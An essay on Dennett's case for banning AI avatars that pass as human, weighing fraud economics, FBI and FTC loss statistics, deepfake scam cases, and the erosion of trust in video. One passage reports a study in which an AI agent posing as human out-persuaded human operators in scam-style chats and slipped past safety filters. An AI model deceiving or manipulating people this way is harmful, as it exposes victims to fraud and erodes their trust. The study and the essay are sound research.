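The four premises support a ban on building only if one adds that whatever a company builds will get out. An avatar that never leaves the laboratory cannot be used to rob anyone and gives nobody a reason to doubt a real caller. Dennett's remark about reproduction partly supports the added premise, which is plausible for openly released models because no one can recall them once others have downloaded them. It is less plausible for a service like Griffin, which the company runs on its own computers and can withdraw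 from a customer. The four premises apply most directly to deceptive use and to release without any control over who the customers are.

### What a forged note takes from honest people

The historian Yuval Noah Harari compares counterfeit humans to counterfeit money in a passage quoted on Goodreads. He argues that if governments acted decisively to protect trust in money, they should do as much to protect trust in humans. He says the only reason they hadn't outlawed counterfeit humans before is that nobody could make them.

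Forged notes harm honest people in several ways. Whoever holds a forged note when a bank spots it loses its face value. Forged notes also push up prices. If there are *M* genuine notes and *F* forged ones, and prices rise in proportion to the number of notes, each genuine note keeps only *M*/(*M* + *F*) of its value, so two forgeries for every hundred genuine notes cost every holder about 2%. Shopkeepers also begin to examine notes or refuse large ones, which burdens customers whose money is good.

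The last of these has the closest equivalent among people. Suppose a video call from a genuine stranger is worth £5 to the person who answers, on average, and a call from a fraudulent avatar costs that person £95 on average. Let *q* be the share of such calls that come from avatars. If the person can't tell the two apart, answering is worthwhile only while

5(1 − *q*) > 95*q*,

that is, while *q* is below 5%. Once more than one call in twenty is fake, a sensible person stops answering strangers, and the honest callers, still the great majority, lose their hearing. The figures are invented, but they show that a small share of fakes can silence many real people when each fake does a lot of damage. They also show how much turns on milder measures. With a reliable check that cost £1 a call, it would pay to go on answering until four calls in five were fake.

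Dennett also thinks that counterfeits could make human contact less valuable. Jones and Bergen take up this point in discussing their typed Turing test, suggesting that simulated company may undermine the value of real company, as fake money debases a currency. *Digital Duplicates, Relational Scarcity, and Value* suggests a mechanism. It describes human relationships as scarce both in number, since a person can keep up only so many, and in depth, since each takes time and emotional effort. Half an hour of a stranger's patience means something partly because the stranger could have spent that time elsewhere. An avatar can be patient for half an hour with very little time or effort from its operator, so a caller who can't tell it from a person can no longer infer anything from that patience.

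The comparison with counterfeit money also fails because it understates one of the harms. A banknote is valuable only because other people accept it, so a forgery that nobody ever detected would serve its holder as well as a real one. But someone who confided for years in an avatar, believing it to be a person, would have missed having a real friend even if the truth never came out.

Banknotes are also interchangeable in a way that people are not. If fake strangers become common, a man may doubt the next stranger who calls, but he need not doubt his brother, whom he can question about their childhood. A replica of his brother is more like a forged signature than a forged banknote, and there is already a good deal of law on impersonating others.

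Dennett's comparison with counterfeit money is weakest when he uses it to propose a remedy. A central bank prints the ring pattern on genuine notes, and copiers will not reproduce anything that carries it, so the system doesn't need the forger's cooperation. Dennett's mark would go on the fakes, so the people who make them would have to cooperate, and a criminal's unmarked avatar would set off no warning. Since people can't be printed with a pattern, the equivalent would be proof of personhood, a credential that real people carry.

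Historians of money might also question the premise that forgery was a crime against trust. Schliesser (2023), a philosopher who had commented on a draft of Dennett's essay, argues in a reply, *Counterfeit digital persons*, that kings hanged forgers to protect their own power. Kings paid their bills and collected taxes in their own coin, and forgery weakened the power this gave them. Counterfeits sometimes helped trade where proper coin was short, and penalties fell in the nineteenth century as power passed to parliaments.

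Tim Worstall, commenting under Schliesser's post, distinguished two kinds of forgery. Making coins from cheap metal destroys confidence in the coinage, while making them from good metal outside the royal mint deprives the king of the fee he charges for minting. An avatar that passes as human is like the cheap metal coin, and Schliesser conceded that the distinction was fair. Lighter penalties don't show that forgery became harmless, since every modern state still forbids it. But money survived the end of hanging for forgery, which counts against Dennett's call for "horrific penalties".

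### Are the harms new, and are the people fake?

One of the philosopher Tim Sommers's two objections to Dennett is that the harms are older than AI. A commenter under Schliesser's post agrees, arguing that fraudsters already use dating apps, liars already have television shows and YouTube channels, and people with the good judgement not to fall for these will not fall for AI either.

The results for Griffin count against that last claim. Griffin-Lite fooled far more people than Tavus's older system, so whether people fall for a fake depends on its quality as well as on their judgement. On the objection that the harms are old, Danaher notes that the powerful could always hire armies of real people to deceive others, but AI gives them more control and much greater scale. A human swindler has to be paid, can hold only one conversation at a time, and may go to the police. An old harm can need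 a new rule if it becomes cheaper to commit. This reply works only if avatars make fraud much cheaper or more effective, which is a question of evidence.

Sommers's other objection is that Dennett's own theory of mind makes it hard to distinguish real people from fake ones. Dennett held that a system has beliefs to the extent that treating it as a believer predicts what it does. If that works for an avatar, then the avatar has beliefs, and it is hard to see what is counterfeit about it. Noetic Engines' *The unimagined preposterousness of counterfeit people* strengthens the objection with Dennett's attack on "philosophical zombies", imaginary beings that behave exactly like conscious humans but have no consciousness. Dennett argued that the idea makes no sense because a being with no detectable difference from a conscious human has no difference at all, which implies that a perfect counterfeit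 person would be a person.

There are good answers to this. A comment on Daily Nous, apparently the one Danaher credits to the philosopher David Wallace, points out that Dennett never equated being a person with having beliefs. Treating a chatbot as if it had beliefs helps a little in predicting what it does, but soon stops helping. Two systems could also be about equally predictable this way even if only one of them felt pain. Schliesser adds that personhood is a moral and legal status that a thing doesn't acquire merely because people find it convenient to treat it as a person.

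The zombie version of the argument relies on two different meanings of "indistinguishable". Dennett's zombies match humans in every possible test, however long, whereas Griffin-Lite's test was one minute on a screen. An avatar can pass that one-minute test and still be nothing like a human, since it can't, for example, meet anyone in person.

The argument for a ban does not need a theory of mind. A caller who takes an avatar for a human believes that there is someone physically at the other end, with a home address, a reputation to lose and a legal duty to answer for what they say. Those beliefs are false whether or not machines can be conscious. Harari's phrase "counterfeit humans" is more careful than Dennett's "counterfeit people". The objection also does not apply to Seth, who never shared Dennett's premise. Seth (2026) argues in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* that consciousness is more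 likely a property of life than of computation, so performing well on a call would not be evidence of a mind.

### Whose power is at stake

Danaher asks who has most to lose from counterfeit people, and suspects it may be people like Dennett and himself. He cites early studies of three kinds of work in which generative AI helped the least skilled workers most, and a couple in which highly skilled workers hardly gained. He argues that if AI erodes the advantage of the well educated, their alarm about fake people may partly be alarm about their own standing, and talk of "personhood" may distract from the economics. He offers this as speculation, and acknowledges that the levelling effect may not last, that the companies that own the AI may gain the most, and that Dennett's fears about manipulation remain.

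A premise can be true even if the motive for arguing it is suspect. The studies are also about software that helps people write and solve problems, which does not need to pass as human, so a ban on indistinguishable avatars would not change the levelling effect.

Danaher closes with a more troublesome point, that AI's threat to freedom doesn't come mainly from its resemblance to people. He is right about manipulation. A ranking algorithm can steer what millions of voters see, and forbidding human-looking avatars would do nothing about it. So Dennett's argument about the control of attention supports much wider regulation of AI or media, and gives only modest support to a rule about avatars. The loss of trust between people is a stronger reason for such a rule, because only a convincing imitation of people can make a patient wonder whether the doctor on her screen exists.

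Schliesser objects mostly to Dennett's picture of politics. He argues that large democracies have never run on the informed consent of the governed. They rely on parties, newspapers, interest groups and civil servants to make up for what voters don't know, and powerful people have controlled public attention for at least a century. He adds that civilisation extends beyond online life, since politicians still vote in person and couples still marry in person.

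A commenter on the post extended this thought to local government, saying that a counterfeit person can join an online argument about a school but cannot attend the school board meeting. Another replied that school boards had moved to Zoom during the pandemic and that some people still wanted to take part that way. A chatbot would have struggled to attend a video meeting in 2023, but an interactive avatar can do it now. The institutions that Schliesser relies on to correct voters' ignorance also do much of their business on screens.

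Schliesser mainly fears overreaction. He borrows the economist Friedrich Hayek's phrase "road to serfdom" for a loss of freedom that nobody intends but a good observer could foresee. Dennett describes a loss of this kind led by AI companies, while Schliesser describes one in which governments frightened of fakes build a surveillance society to make sure everyone is real. Schliesser still wants lawmakers to take expert evidence at once and draft with care.

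How much this counts against a ban depends on who would be inspected under it. A rule for companies that build avatars requires officials to inspect those companies. Dennett's warning system requires software on every phone and television to examine whatever arrives, which is much closer to what Schliesser fears. A system in which people must prove they are human before anyone will talk to them is also much closer to it. On this point, a ban aimed at makers looks better than some supposedly milder measures, provided it works. If unmarked avatars spread anyway, governments would be under pressure to start checking people as well.

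### Deception without loss

Suppose a widower rings a bereavement line and talks for half an hour to a kind volunteer on video. The advice is sound, the call is free, and he sleeps better. A month later he learns that the volunteer was an avatar. He was not defrauded, and one call hardly damages public trust, but many people would say the charity wronged him. It had led him to believe that the volunteer was a person, and he relied on that belief in deciding what to reveal and to whom.

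This argument against counterfeit people doesn't depend on forecasts, or on the view, associated with Kant, that lying is always wrong. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) gives the example of someone who lies about military service to gain some advantage, and who plausibly does wrong even if nobody suffers much harm. The paper is about humans deceiving an AI during its testing, but its reasoning applies here too. It treats deception as worse when it is on a large scale and when it mainly benefits someone other than the person deceived. Both conditions hold when a company replaces its telephone staff with avatars and lets callers think they are talking to people.

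The principle has limits. People who consent to a deception are not wronged by it, as with players of a Turing test who know that one of their partners is a machine. Some deceptions are also too slight to matter. Call-centre workers often use invented first names, and few customers would feel cheated if they found out. A reasonable test is whether the person would have acted differently had they known the truth. The widower would have, but someone who spent forty seconds changing a delivery address probably would not.

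*Who are you?* (2026), a study of AI copies of particular people, comes to a similar view. It recommends that real deployments generally disclose the AI and obtain consent, with undisclosed impersonation limited to narrow, low-stakes cases. Its experiments relied on deception, which it defends as necessary for measurement. It also reports that close friends could still detect the copies from small oddities of speech. It suggests that these flaws may be worth keeping because they naturally limit impersonation, a safeguard that companies are removing when they compete to eliminate every such flaw.

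Disclosing that an avatar is an AI doesn't prevent every form of deception. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that a robot cannot at present mean what it says or have feelings for anyone, and warns against machines that lead people to see more emotion in them than there is. An avatar that has identified itself as an AI can still look moved by a widower's story. But he would at least know it was an AI, and could decide how much to make of its expression, as he does with an actor.

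The wrong of deception is, by itself, a firm but narrow ground for a ban. It applies to operators who hide what their avatars are in matters where people would care. It doesn't apply when callers know that a lifelike avatar is one, and it applies to manufacturers only if they sell the product for deceiving people or know that customers will use it that way.

The law would also need a way to act on it. Courts normally award damages to a person who has suffered a loss, and here the person has none. Damage to public trust presents the opposite difficulty, because the loss is spread so widely that no single victim can show much. *Unsettled Law* (2024) asks whether tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, should recognise that kind of harm even where there is "no single, concrete harm". It also raises the alternative of requiring every AI, under threat of severe penalties, to reveal conspicuously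 that it is not human and to repeat the reminder at reasonable intervals.

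## What indistinguishable avatars add to scams

Courts can handle fraud more easily than damage to public trust, because each victim can name a sum of money. The case for a ban relies on indistinguishable avatars greatly helping fraudsters. That is plausible at first sight, since many organisations treat a face on a screen as a check on who is calling. *Tavus and face-to-face AI* (Neely, 2026) gives examples such as online identity checks, medical appointments by video and short calls in which someone approves a payment. It is harder to say how much fraud a convincing face would add to what criminals already manage without one.

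### Cheaper calls and more convincing calls

An avatar could make each fraudulent call cheaper, because software replaces a human caller, or it could make each call more likely to succeed. If a theft brings in *V* dollars, a share *s* of calls succeed and each call costs *c*, the average profit per call is

*sV* − *c*.

These invented figures compare the effect of cheaper calls with that of a higher success rate. A fraudster who steals $2,000 in 1% of calls takes an average of $20 a call. If a human caller's time costs $30 a call, the fraudster loses $10 on each one. If an avatar makes the call for $3 of computing, the fraudster earns $17. Doubling the success rate raises the average take to $40.

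| Profit per call (invented figures) | 1% of calls succeed | 2% of calls succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Human caller, $30 a call | −$10 | +$10 |
| Avatar, $3 a call | +$17 | +$37 |

Either change turns a loss into a profit, but cheaper calls produce more victims when money is the limit. With $30,000, a fraudster can make 1,000 human calls and rob 10 people, or make 10,000 avatar calls and rob 100. Doubling the success rate of the human calls would produce only 20 victims. If the fraudster runs out of people to call before running out of money, cheaper calls add few victims, while doubling the success rate still doubles the number.

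The cost of a call matters more for small thefts than for large ones. When a fraudster is trying to steal $1 million, a call with a 1% chance of success is worth $10,000 on average. Cutting the cost of that call from $30 to $3 makes little difference, while doubling the success rate adds another $10,000. For smaller thefts, at a 1% success rate, a $30 call is profitable only if the target has more than $3,000 to lose, while a $3 call is profitable above $300. Cheaper calls therefore make it profitable to target people with modest savings.

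Automation makes calls cheaper however the avatar looks, but they are profitable only if enough people stay on the line. Suppose that people who recognise the avatar never pay, and that people who take it for a human pay as often as they would pay a human caller. The average take per call is then $20 times the avatar's pass rate. Tavus measured a pass rate of 2.4% for its older system, which gives a take of 48 cents, less than the $3 the call costs. Griffin-Lite's 48% gives $9.60, a profit of $6.60. The break-even pass rate is 15%, so an avatar can be useful for fraud while it is still much less convincing than a person.

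The effect of realism on scammers' success rate is less obvious. A human caller already looks human, so an invented face can at best match that. An avatar can be more convincing than its operator mainly by changing who seems to be calling. A man of fifty can appear as a young woman, and a scammer using a replica of a chief executive can exploit employees' trust in the real one.

### What the official figures count

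The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received just over a million complaints of internet crime in 2025, according to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Losses came to $20.9 billion, 26% more than the year before. For the first time, the FBI also reported how many complaints were "AI related". There were 22,364, with losses of $893 million, or 4.3% of all losses.

The FBI classes a complaint as AI-related if the information in it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". This definition may include a complaint about a bogus "AI trading" product even if a human ran the whole deception, and it will miss one from a victim who spent three months confiding in a language model without ever learning that it was one.

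| Type of fraud, 2025 | All reported losses | AI-related losses | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Tech or customer support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
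| Employment | $363 million | $13 million | 3.5% |

Business email compromise is fraud against organisations that send large payments, often by someone posing as an executive or supplier. The AI-related shares are slightly too low because the FBI's breakdown by type of crime covers only about $799 million of the $893 million. The figures also combine chatbot scripts, cloned voices, recorded video and live faces, so they don't show how much money fraudsters took using avatars.

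The FBI suggests that the gap between the $632 million and the total for investment fraud shows that many victims don't realise how far AI was involved. Some surely don't, but the gap would look the same if most investment fraud used no AI.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, told Congress in *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026) that reported fraud losses in 2025 were $15.9 billion, including $3.5 billion from imposter scams. The FTC's database includes reports from the FBI's complaint centre, so adding the two agencies' totals would count some victims twice. Both totals are also far below the true losses. The FTC cites a study in which only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, and estimates that true losses in 2024 could have been as high as $195.9 billion.

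Interpol, the international police organisation, puts worldwide fraud losses in 2025 at $442 billion but calls the figure "one estimate", as quoted in Help Net Security's *Global fraud losses climb to $442 billion*. Interpol also considers AI-enhanced fraud 4.5 times as profitable as traditional methods, according to Rediff's *Interpol Warns of Soaring Financial Fraud Fueled by AI* (2026). That ratio may overstate how much AI adds to profits, because the best organised gangs are probably the quickest to adopt AI and would earn more than others even without it.

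### Cases with a fake face or voice

The best-known case dates from early 2024, when an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent fraudsters about US$25 million. Information Age's *CEO deepfakes used to steal $190 million* (2026), which doesn't name the firm, says the employee had joined a video call with a fake version of the company's chief financial officer. Hong Kong police said at the time that they believed the fraudsters had prepared the footage in advance from existing videos and added AI voices, though people often cite the case as a live deepfake. An unexpected question can expose a recording because a recording can't answer it. A live avatar would remove that check, but the Arup fraud succeeded without a live avatar.

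In a newer and larger case, prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment on 5 November 2026 against three men over the theft of about $129 million. The U.S. Department of Justice's press release, *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026), uses "super intelligence" to mean AI. Police arrested the men in Spain and the United Kingdom between June and September, and the United States is seeking their extradition, so the allegations have not been tested in court.

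ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, three men targeted thousands of companies over more than a year and a half. In the alleged scheme, an employee in accounts would get an email from the supposed chief executive about a confidential deal, followed by a phone or video call in which AI mimicked the executive's voice and sometimes face. The caller then referred the employee to a lawyer, who asked for the money. One of the accused allegedly played the lawyers, reading from a handwritten script. A British financial technology firm lost $11.6 million, a Missouri hospital system $4.8 million and a Rhode Island bank $2.7 million. A human caller's wages are negligible next to these sums, so AI helped the group by making them more believable. Neither ABC News nor Information Age reports whether the executive's face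 was live or recorded.

Romance scammers have used faces on live video for some time. *Deepfake Crypto Scams* (Stone, 2026) describes a ring that Hong Kong police broke up in October 2024. A woman would text a stranger, apparently by mistake, and strike up a friendship. The victims later saw her on video calls, with an AI-generated face, and put money into a fake cryptocurrency platform. Police said the ring took more than $46 million.

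Much of this fraud comes from scam compounds, guarded sites in Southeast Asia where crime syndicates force trafficked people to befriend strangers online. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 145 people who had worked in such operations, most of them survivors of trafficking. In the 34 interviews that covered AI, at least three-quarters of the insiders described short "verification" calls, in which an operator uses a face swap to reassure a victim who wants to see who is writing. Video calls are otherwise rare, and operators rely mostly on text.

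Some criminals also use fake faces or voices to get hired. The FBI describes online job interviews in which the applicant's lips don't quite match the voice, or a cough is heard but not seen. These applicants usually seem to want access to the employer's computer network, so direct losses are small. AI-related employment scams of every kind cost victims less than $13 million in 2025. But that figure leaves out whatever a false employee later steals or sabotages. The FBI issued two warnings that year about North Korean IT workers who take remote jobs under false identities, one of which concerned extortion with stolen data.

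Better avatars would make the most immediate difference in hiring fraud, because Griffin generates sound and picture together and so should remove the mismatches that interviewers have noticed. Interviewers also have no memory of the applicant to compare with the face on the screen.

In all these accounts, people planned the fraud and, where the reports give details, took part in the conversations. None of the accounts describes an AI conducting a fraudulent video call from start to finish.

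### AI against human operators

The team that interviewed the compound workers also ran an experiment on trust. They told 22 volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online. For seven days, each volunteer texted on WhatsApp with two partners, a university employee with six hours of training in the scammers' methods and an AI agent that ran mostly on Claude Sonnet 3.7. The agent made small typing errors and paused before it replied. Both partners followed an agenda modelled on real scam playbooks, and the volunteers thought both were human.

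On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless phone app, which stood in for the fraudulent investment app a real scammer would recommend. The AI persuaded 46% of volunteers, and the human persuaded 18%. The volunteers also sent the AI 70% to 80% of their messages and trusted it more, and one described it as a very good listener.

With 22 people, those percentages correspond to roughly ten volunteers against four. If one treats the two results as independent, the 95% interval for the 28-point gap runs from about 1 point to 54. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human partners recommended a puzzle app, so some people may have preferred the AI's app itself. Gressel and colleagues point out that the human partners were office staff, who lacked the fear and months of practice that drive a scam-compound worker. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step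 than sending someone your savings.

The result is still the best available evidence that software can raise the success rate of scams as well as cut their cost. The volunteers never saw a face or heard a voice, which suggests that the gain comes from patience and attention. A live avatar would bring the same patience and attention to video calls, where the syndicates still need a person on camera.

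### Most fraud needs no face

A fair objection is that fraud is booming without convincing avatars. According to the FTC's testimony, fraudsters most often made contact by text message in 2025, while contact through social media led to the largest total losses, over $2 billion in the fiscal year. Reports of government imposters rose 40%, partly because of fake messages about unpaid road tolls, according to an agency alert reprinted in Hays Post's *FTC* (2026).

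Scammers can also steal very large sums with messages or voices alone. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *Italy's top bank hit by an AI messaging scam* that Fideuram, a private bank in the Intesa Sanpaolo group, lost nearly €100 million after its chairman believed he was talking to a lawyer. A Hong Kong man lost $1.27 million to WhatsApp voice notes in which AI imitated his father, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not blindly trust voice messages’*. Interpol describes criminals in the Asia-Pacific region who mimicked executives' voices during live phone calls to get transfers approved.

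Statistics on first contact leave out some of what a face contributes to a scam. The Hong Kong romance ring opened with a text, so a count by contact method would list its victims under text messages, even though an AI face later helped keep them engaged. Fraudsters use video when a target has doubts. A better avatar would help them most with people who now refuse to continue without seeing the other person, and nobody has measured how many such people there are.

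If perfect avatars had doubled the losses from romance fraud in 2025, the FBI's total for reported losses that year would have been 4.5% higher. Doubling the losses from business email compromise would have added 15%. Those would be serious harms, but the total grew by 26% in a single year before Griffin existed.

### Criminals already have face-swapping tools

A related objection, that syndicates already using face swaps gain little from synthetic people, is largely right for a single short call. A face-swapped operator is a real person who listens, hesitates and laughs at the right moments, and the swap only has to hold up for a minute or two.

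A face-swapped call still needs a person on the line, but an avatar could hold hundreds of calls at once, in any language, for as long as the victims wanted to talk. Gressel and colleagues found that 87% of the staff in one scam compound division worked on first contact and trust-building, the scripted stages that software could most easily take over. Senior specialists handle the final request for money, which insiders thought too delicate to leave to a machine.

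Insiders said that trafficked workers still cost syndicates less than commercial AI models, so cutting labour costs is a fairly weak reason for them to adopt avatars. The hypothetical $30 call would be far too expensive for a compound. The saving is bigger for fraudsters who have to pay wages, and it will grow for everyone as AI gets cheaper. Syndicates that replaced workers with software would also have no dormitories for police to raid. The change would be good for the forced labourers, but hardly for the people being scammed.

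Commercial tools still matter even though criminal ones exist. All 34 insiders who discussed AI said their operations used ChatGPT every day, generally through software that hid their location, even though some syndicates employ AI specialists. Criminals seem to use the best product they can get. Companies that sell avatars could therefore make fraud harder by choosing their customers carefully, at least until openly released models catch up. Lyon reports that Tavus has acknowledged that Griffin raises safety questions it must deal with before a public release.

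Screening the conversations looks much less promising. Gressel and colleagues ran their romance-baiting dialogues through three popular safety filters, which flagged none of them. A stranger who is kind, remembers a birthday and asks about work says nothing objectionable until asking for money, and an avatar company that monitored its customers' calls would face the same problem.

### Call-backs and payment delays

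Some defences work however realistic the avatar is. In a call-back, the employee hangs up and dials a number from the company's own records. Because this doesn't depend on the caller's appearance, a flawless replica of a chief executive works no better than a poor one. Neely recommends call-backs for high-stakes decisions, along with meeting in person and confirming payment changes through a second channel "that the caller did not supply".

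That last condition matters because the employees in the New York case did deal with a second person, a lawyer at a well-known firm, but the supposed chief executive had referred them to the lawyer. According to Information Age, the lawyer's script was also meant to dissuade victims from discussing the matter with colleagues. Requiring a colleague to phone the executive on a known number before anyone releases a large payment should stop this kind of fraud, provided that staff follow the rule even when a very senior person seems to be in a hurry.

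Families can also agree on a codeword, which TechRadar's experts recommend as a defense against cloned voices. The FBI recorded over $5 million in losses in 2025 from AI-related "distress" scams, in which a cloned voice begs a relative for help.

An invented person is harder to check than an impersonated one. A woman who has fallen for a man on a video call has no company switchboard to ring and no older number for him, because he exists only on the channel the fraudster controls. She can insist on meeting in person, which no avatar can do, but this demands more of her than any other defence that doesn't depend on the face, and the fraudster can make excuses for months.

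Payment delays help when a victim is acting in a panic. A bank that holds a large transfer for a day gives an employee time to speak to a colleague, or a grandmother time to reach her grandson. A delay does much less when a scammer has spent weeks building a friendship, because the victim will still trust the scammer the next day. Victims also pay by means other than bank transfer. According to ASIS International, 72% of investment frauds involved cryptocurrency, and the FBI received about 725 complaints in 2025 about couriers who collected cash or gold in person, with losses of $312 million. Banks can still sometimes intervene, since many people must move money out of an account before they can buy cryptocurrency or gold. The FTC found that victims lost more in total through bank payments than through any other payment method.

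In the cost model, a human caller costs $30 a call and succeeds 2% of the time, for an average take of $40 a call. Call-backs and delays make this fraud unprofitable if they stop more than 25% of thefts. With a $3 avatar, they would have to stop more than 85% at a 1% success rate, or more than 92.5% at a 2% success rate. A call-back protects the person who makes it equally well in either case, but cheaper calls let fraudsters tolerate more failures and keep calling other people.

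These defences weaken the fraud premise most for companies, which can write and enforce procedures, and least for individuals in a private relationship with someone who doesn't exist.

### Who is most exposed

People over 60 lose far more money to online fraud than any other age group. In 2025 they reported $7.7 billion of losses to the FBI, 59% more than in 2024. They bore 63% of the losses from romance fraud and just over half of those from government impersonation. People over 60 filed 14% of the complaints that mentioned AI but bore 39% of the losses in those complaints, with an average loss of about $112,000, compared with about $28,000 for everyone else, including those who gave no age.

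Those figures don't show that older people are easier to fool. They often have more savings to lose, which would raise their average loss even if they fell for fewer scams. Their share of AI-related losses is also close to their 37% share of all losses, so AI has not so far shifted the burden of fraud towards them. Better reasons for concern are the voice experiment, in which older listeners were worse at recognising machines, and a long rise in very large losses. ConsumerAffairs' *Older Americans lost $2.4 billion to scams in 2024, FTC says* attributes that rise to more victims reporting losses of $100,000 or more. It also notes that phone scams had the highest median loss among older people, and a phone call is easy to turn into a video call.

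Risk depends on more than age. The compound workers told Gressel and colleagues that they chose targets for their loneliness, eagerness to connect, low scepticism and money. Lyon recalls the death of a 76-year-old man in 2025 after a fall on his way to visit "Big sis Billie", a Facebook chatbot that he believed was a real woman in New York. No fraudster was involved, and the chatbot communicated only in text. An avatar with a warm face would presumably make such a mistake easier, and a fraudster could exploit it without having to find lonely people one at a time.

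The workers also dropped people with little money, because weeks of friendly conversation with them were too expensive. If an avatar can provide those weeks of conversation for a few dollars, scammers no longer have that reason to drop them. People who have already lost money are also at risk, because fraudsters return to them posing as lawyers or officials who can recover it. ASIS International reports that the FBI's complaint centre received more than 10,500 complaints about such recovery scams in 2025, with estimated losses of $1.4 billion. In one scheme, the fraudsters impersonated the centre's employees.

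## What indistinguishable avatars do to trust in online speech

Besides fraud, Seth and Dennett fear a general loss of trust in what people say and show online. Arguments about this loss tend to confuse three effects that can happen separately. People may believe a fake, disbelieve something genuine because it could have been a fake, or stop dealing with strangers online altogether.

In a Nautilus essay, Seth predicts that people will withdraw, while Dennett feared that citizens would either be manipulated or stop paying attention. Of the three harms, only belief in fakes requires an avatar to fool someone. Avatars can also lead people to disbelieve an honest caller or not answer him, even if neither he nor they have ever encountered one.

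### How a convincing face loses its value as evidence

A human-looking face on a call is evidence that a person is there. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how strong that evidence is. Take the number of real people among callers for every avatar, and call it the odds. Once a viewer judges a caller to be human,

new odds = old odds × *p*(human) / *p*(avatar),

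where *p*(human) and *p*(avatar) are again the shares of real people and of avatars that viewers take for human. Assume that viewers accept real callers 90% of the time. Tavus's older system passed about 2% of the time in the company's own trial, so looking human multiplied the odds by 0.90/0.02, or 45. Griffin-Lite passed 48% of the time, which cuts the multiplier to 0.90/0.48, a little under 2.

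Now suppose a fifth of callers are avatars. With the older system, about 0.6% of callers who look human would be fake. With Griffin-Lite, 12% would be. If avatars passed as human as often as real people do, the share would stay at 20%, and a caller's appearance would not help anyone judge whether the caller was real.

That change can alter what a sensible person does. In the earlier example, with £5 to gain from a genuine call and £95 to lose from a fake one, answering strangers was worthwhile only while fewer than 5% of callers were fake. If the person can first look at the caller, at no cost, and hang up on anyone who seems artificial, talking to the human-looking callers stops being worthwhile once avatars reach the share of all callers shown in the last column of the table.

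| Avatars taken for human | Effect of "looks human" on the odds | Fakes among human-looking callers, if a fifth of all callers are avatars | Share of avatars at which it pays to stop talking to strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | × 45 | 0.6% | 70% |
| 48% | × 1.9 | 12% | 9% |
| 90% | × 1 | 20% | 5% |

With the older avatars, a person could keep talking to strangers even if most callers were fakes. With avatars as good as Griffin-Lite, the same person should stop once one caller in eleven is an avatar. If a fifth of callers are avatars, 88% of the human-looking callers this person hangs up on are real people.

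Viewers' suspicions also become less accurate as avatars improve. Among callers whom viewers reject as artificial, 29% would be real people if avatars passed as real 2% of the time, and 43% would be if avatars passed 48% of the time.

The result depends as much on how common avatars are as on how convincing they are. If only one caller in a hundred were an avatar, about 0.5% of human-looking callers would be fake even at Griffin-Lite's pass rate, no worse than if older avatars made a fifth of all calls. Avatars presumably make up far less than a fifth of ordinary video callers today, since Tavus has not yet put Griffin on its platform. The one-in-five calculation describes what happens if avatars become both convincing and common, and fraudsters have a reason to make them common because the calls are cheap.

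### Recordings as a backstop for testimony

Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, explains why a loss of this kind might spread beyond the calls themselves. Most of what we know comes from other people's testimony, and trusting it is reasonable partly because people who lie or talk nonsense get a bad reputation. Recordings support this trust by correcting false testimony, as a tape did in 1974 when it showed that Richard Nixon had ordered the CIA to interfere in the Watergate inquiry. They also discourage false testimony, because anyone who describes a public event knows that a camera may have recorded it. Rini thinks this second effect matters more, although it is harder to see.

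Rini expects trouble to come from "backstop crises", public rows about whether a recording is genuine. In one of her imagined cases, a politician appears by live video on a news programme and says something offensive. The politician's staff then insist that it was an actor whose face had been swapped for the politician's in real time. Experts argue for weeks about a blink or the movement of a lip, and viewers side with their party. Whichever side wins, everybody has learned that a recording can't settle an argument. An interactive avatar would make the staff's excuse easier to believe, because no actor would be needed.

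Trust in video may not survive fakery the way trust in photographs has. People have known for decades that photographs can mislead and still use them as evidence, but Rini argues that losing faith in video would be a bigger shock because moving pictures with sound feel much more like reality. She also points out that a doubter could once ask for a second recording of the same event, while software can now produce one that agrees with the first. Live avatars go further because they can also answer follow-up questions, the traditional way to test a doubtful witness.

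Don Fallis, a philosopher at Northeastern University, describes the loss as one of information. In Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) he says that once fakes are cheap and easy, videos would be "no more evidential, no more probative, than a drawing". His paper *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* relies on the philosopher Brian Skyrms's theory of signals, in which a signal carries information to the extent that it changes the probabilities of what it might be about. This information can be measured in bits, with a fair coin toss carrying one bit. In the video calls above, if a fifth of callers are avatars, a human-looking face carries about 0.28 bits when avatars pass as human 2% of the time and about 0.035 bits when they pass 48% of the time. It carries none when avatars pass as often as real people do.

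*Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos* adds that viewers can lose knowledge without making a mistake. The title refers to a thought experiment in which a driver sees a real barn, unaware that all the others in the district are painted fronts. The driver's belief that it is a barn is true, but only by luck. Most beliefs that people form from online videos may likewise stay true, yet be unsafe if they could easily have watched a sophisticated fake next. This standard is very strict, since one nearby fake may be enough for a belief to fail it. For someone deciding whether to trust a caller, the proportion of fakes matters more.

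### Trust in the source

Several philosophers think all this rests on a false picture of how recordings came to be trusted. In *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, Habgood-Coote (2023) argues that people rely on a social practice with rules, and never relied on the camera alone. He borrows an example from the philosopher Dominic Lopes. Newsrooms switched to digital photographs, which are easy to alter, and no catastrophe followed, because the profession punishes those who doctor them. Habgood-Coote also doubts that testimony needs a different kind of evidence to back it up, since one person's account can be checked against another's.

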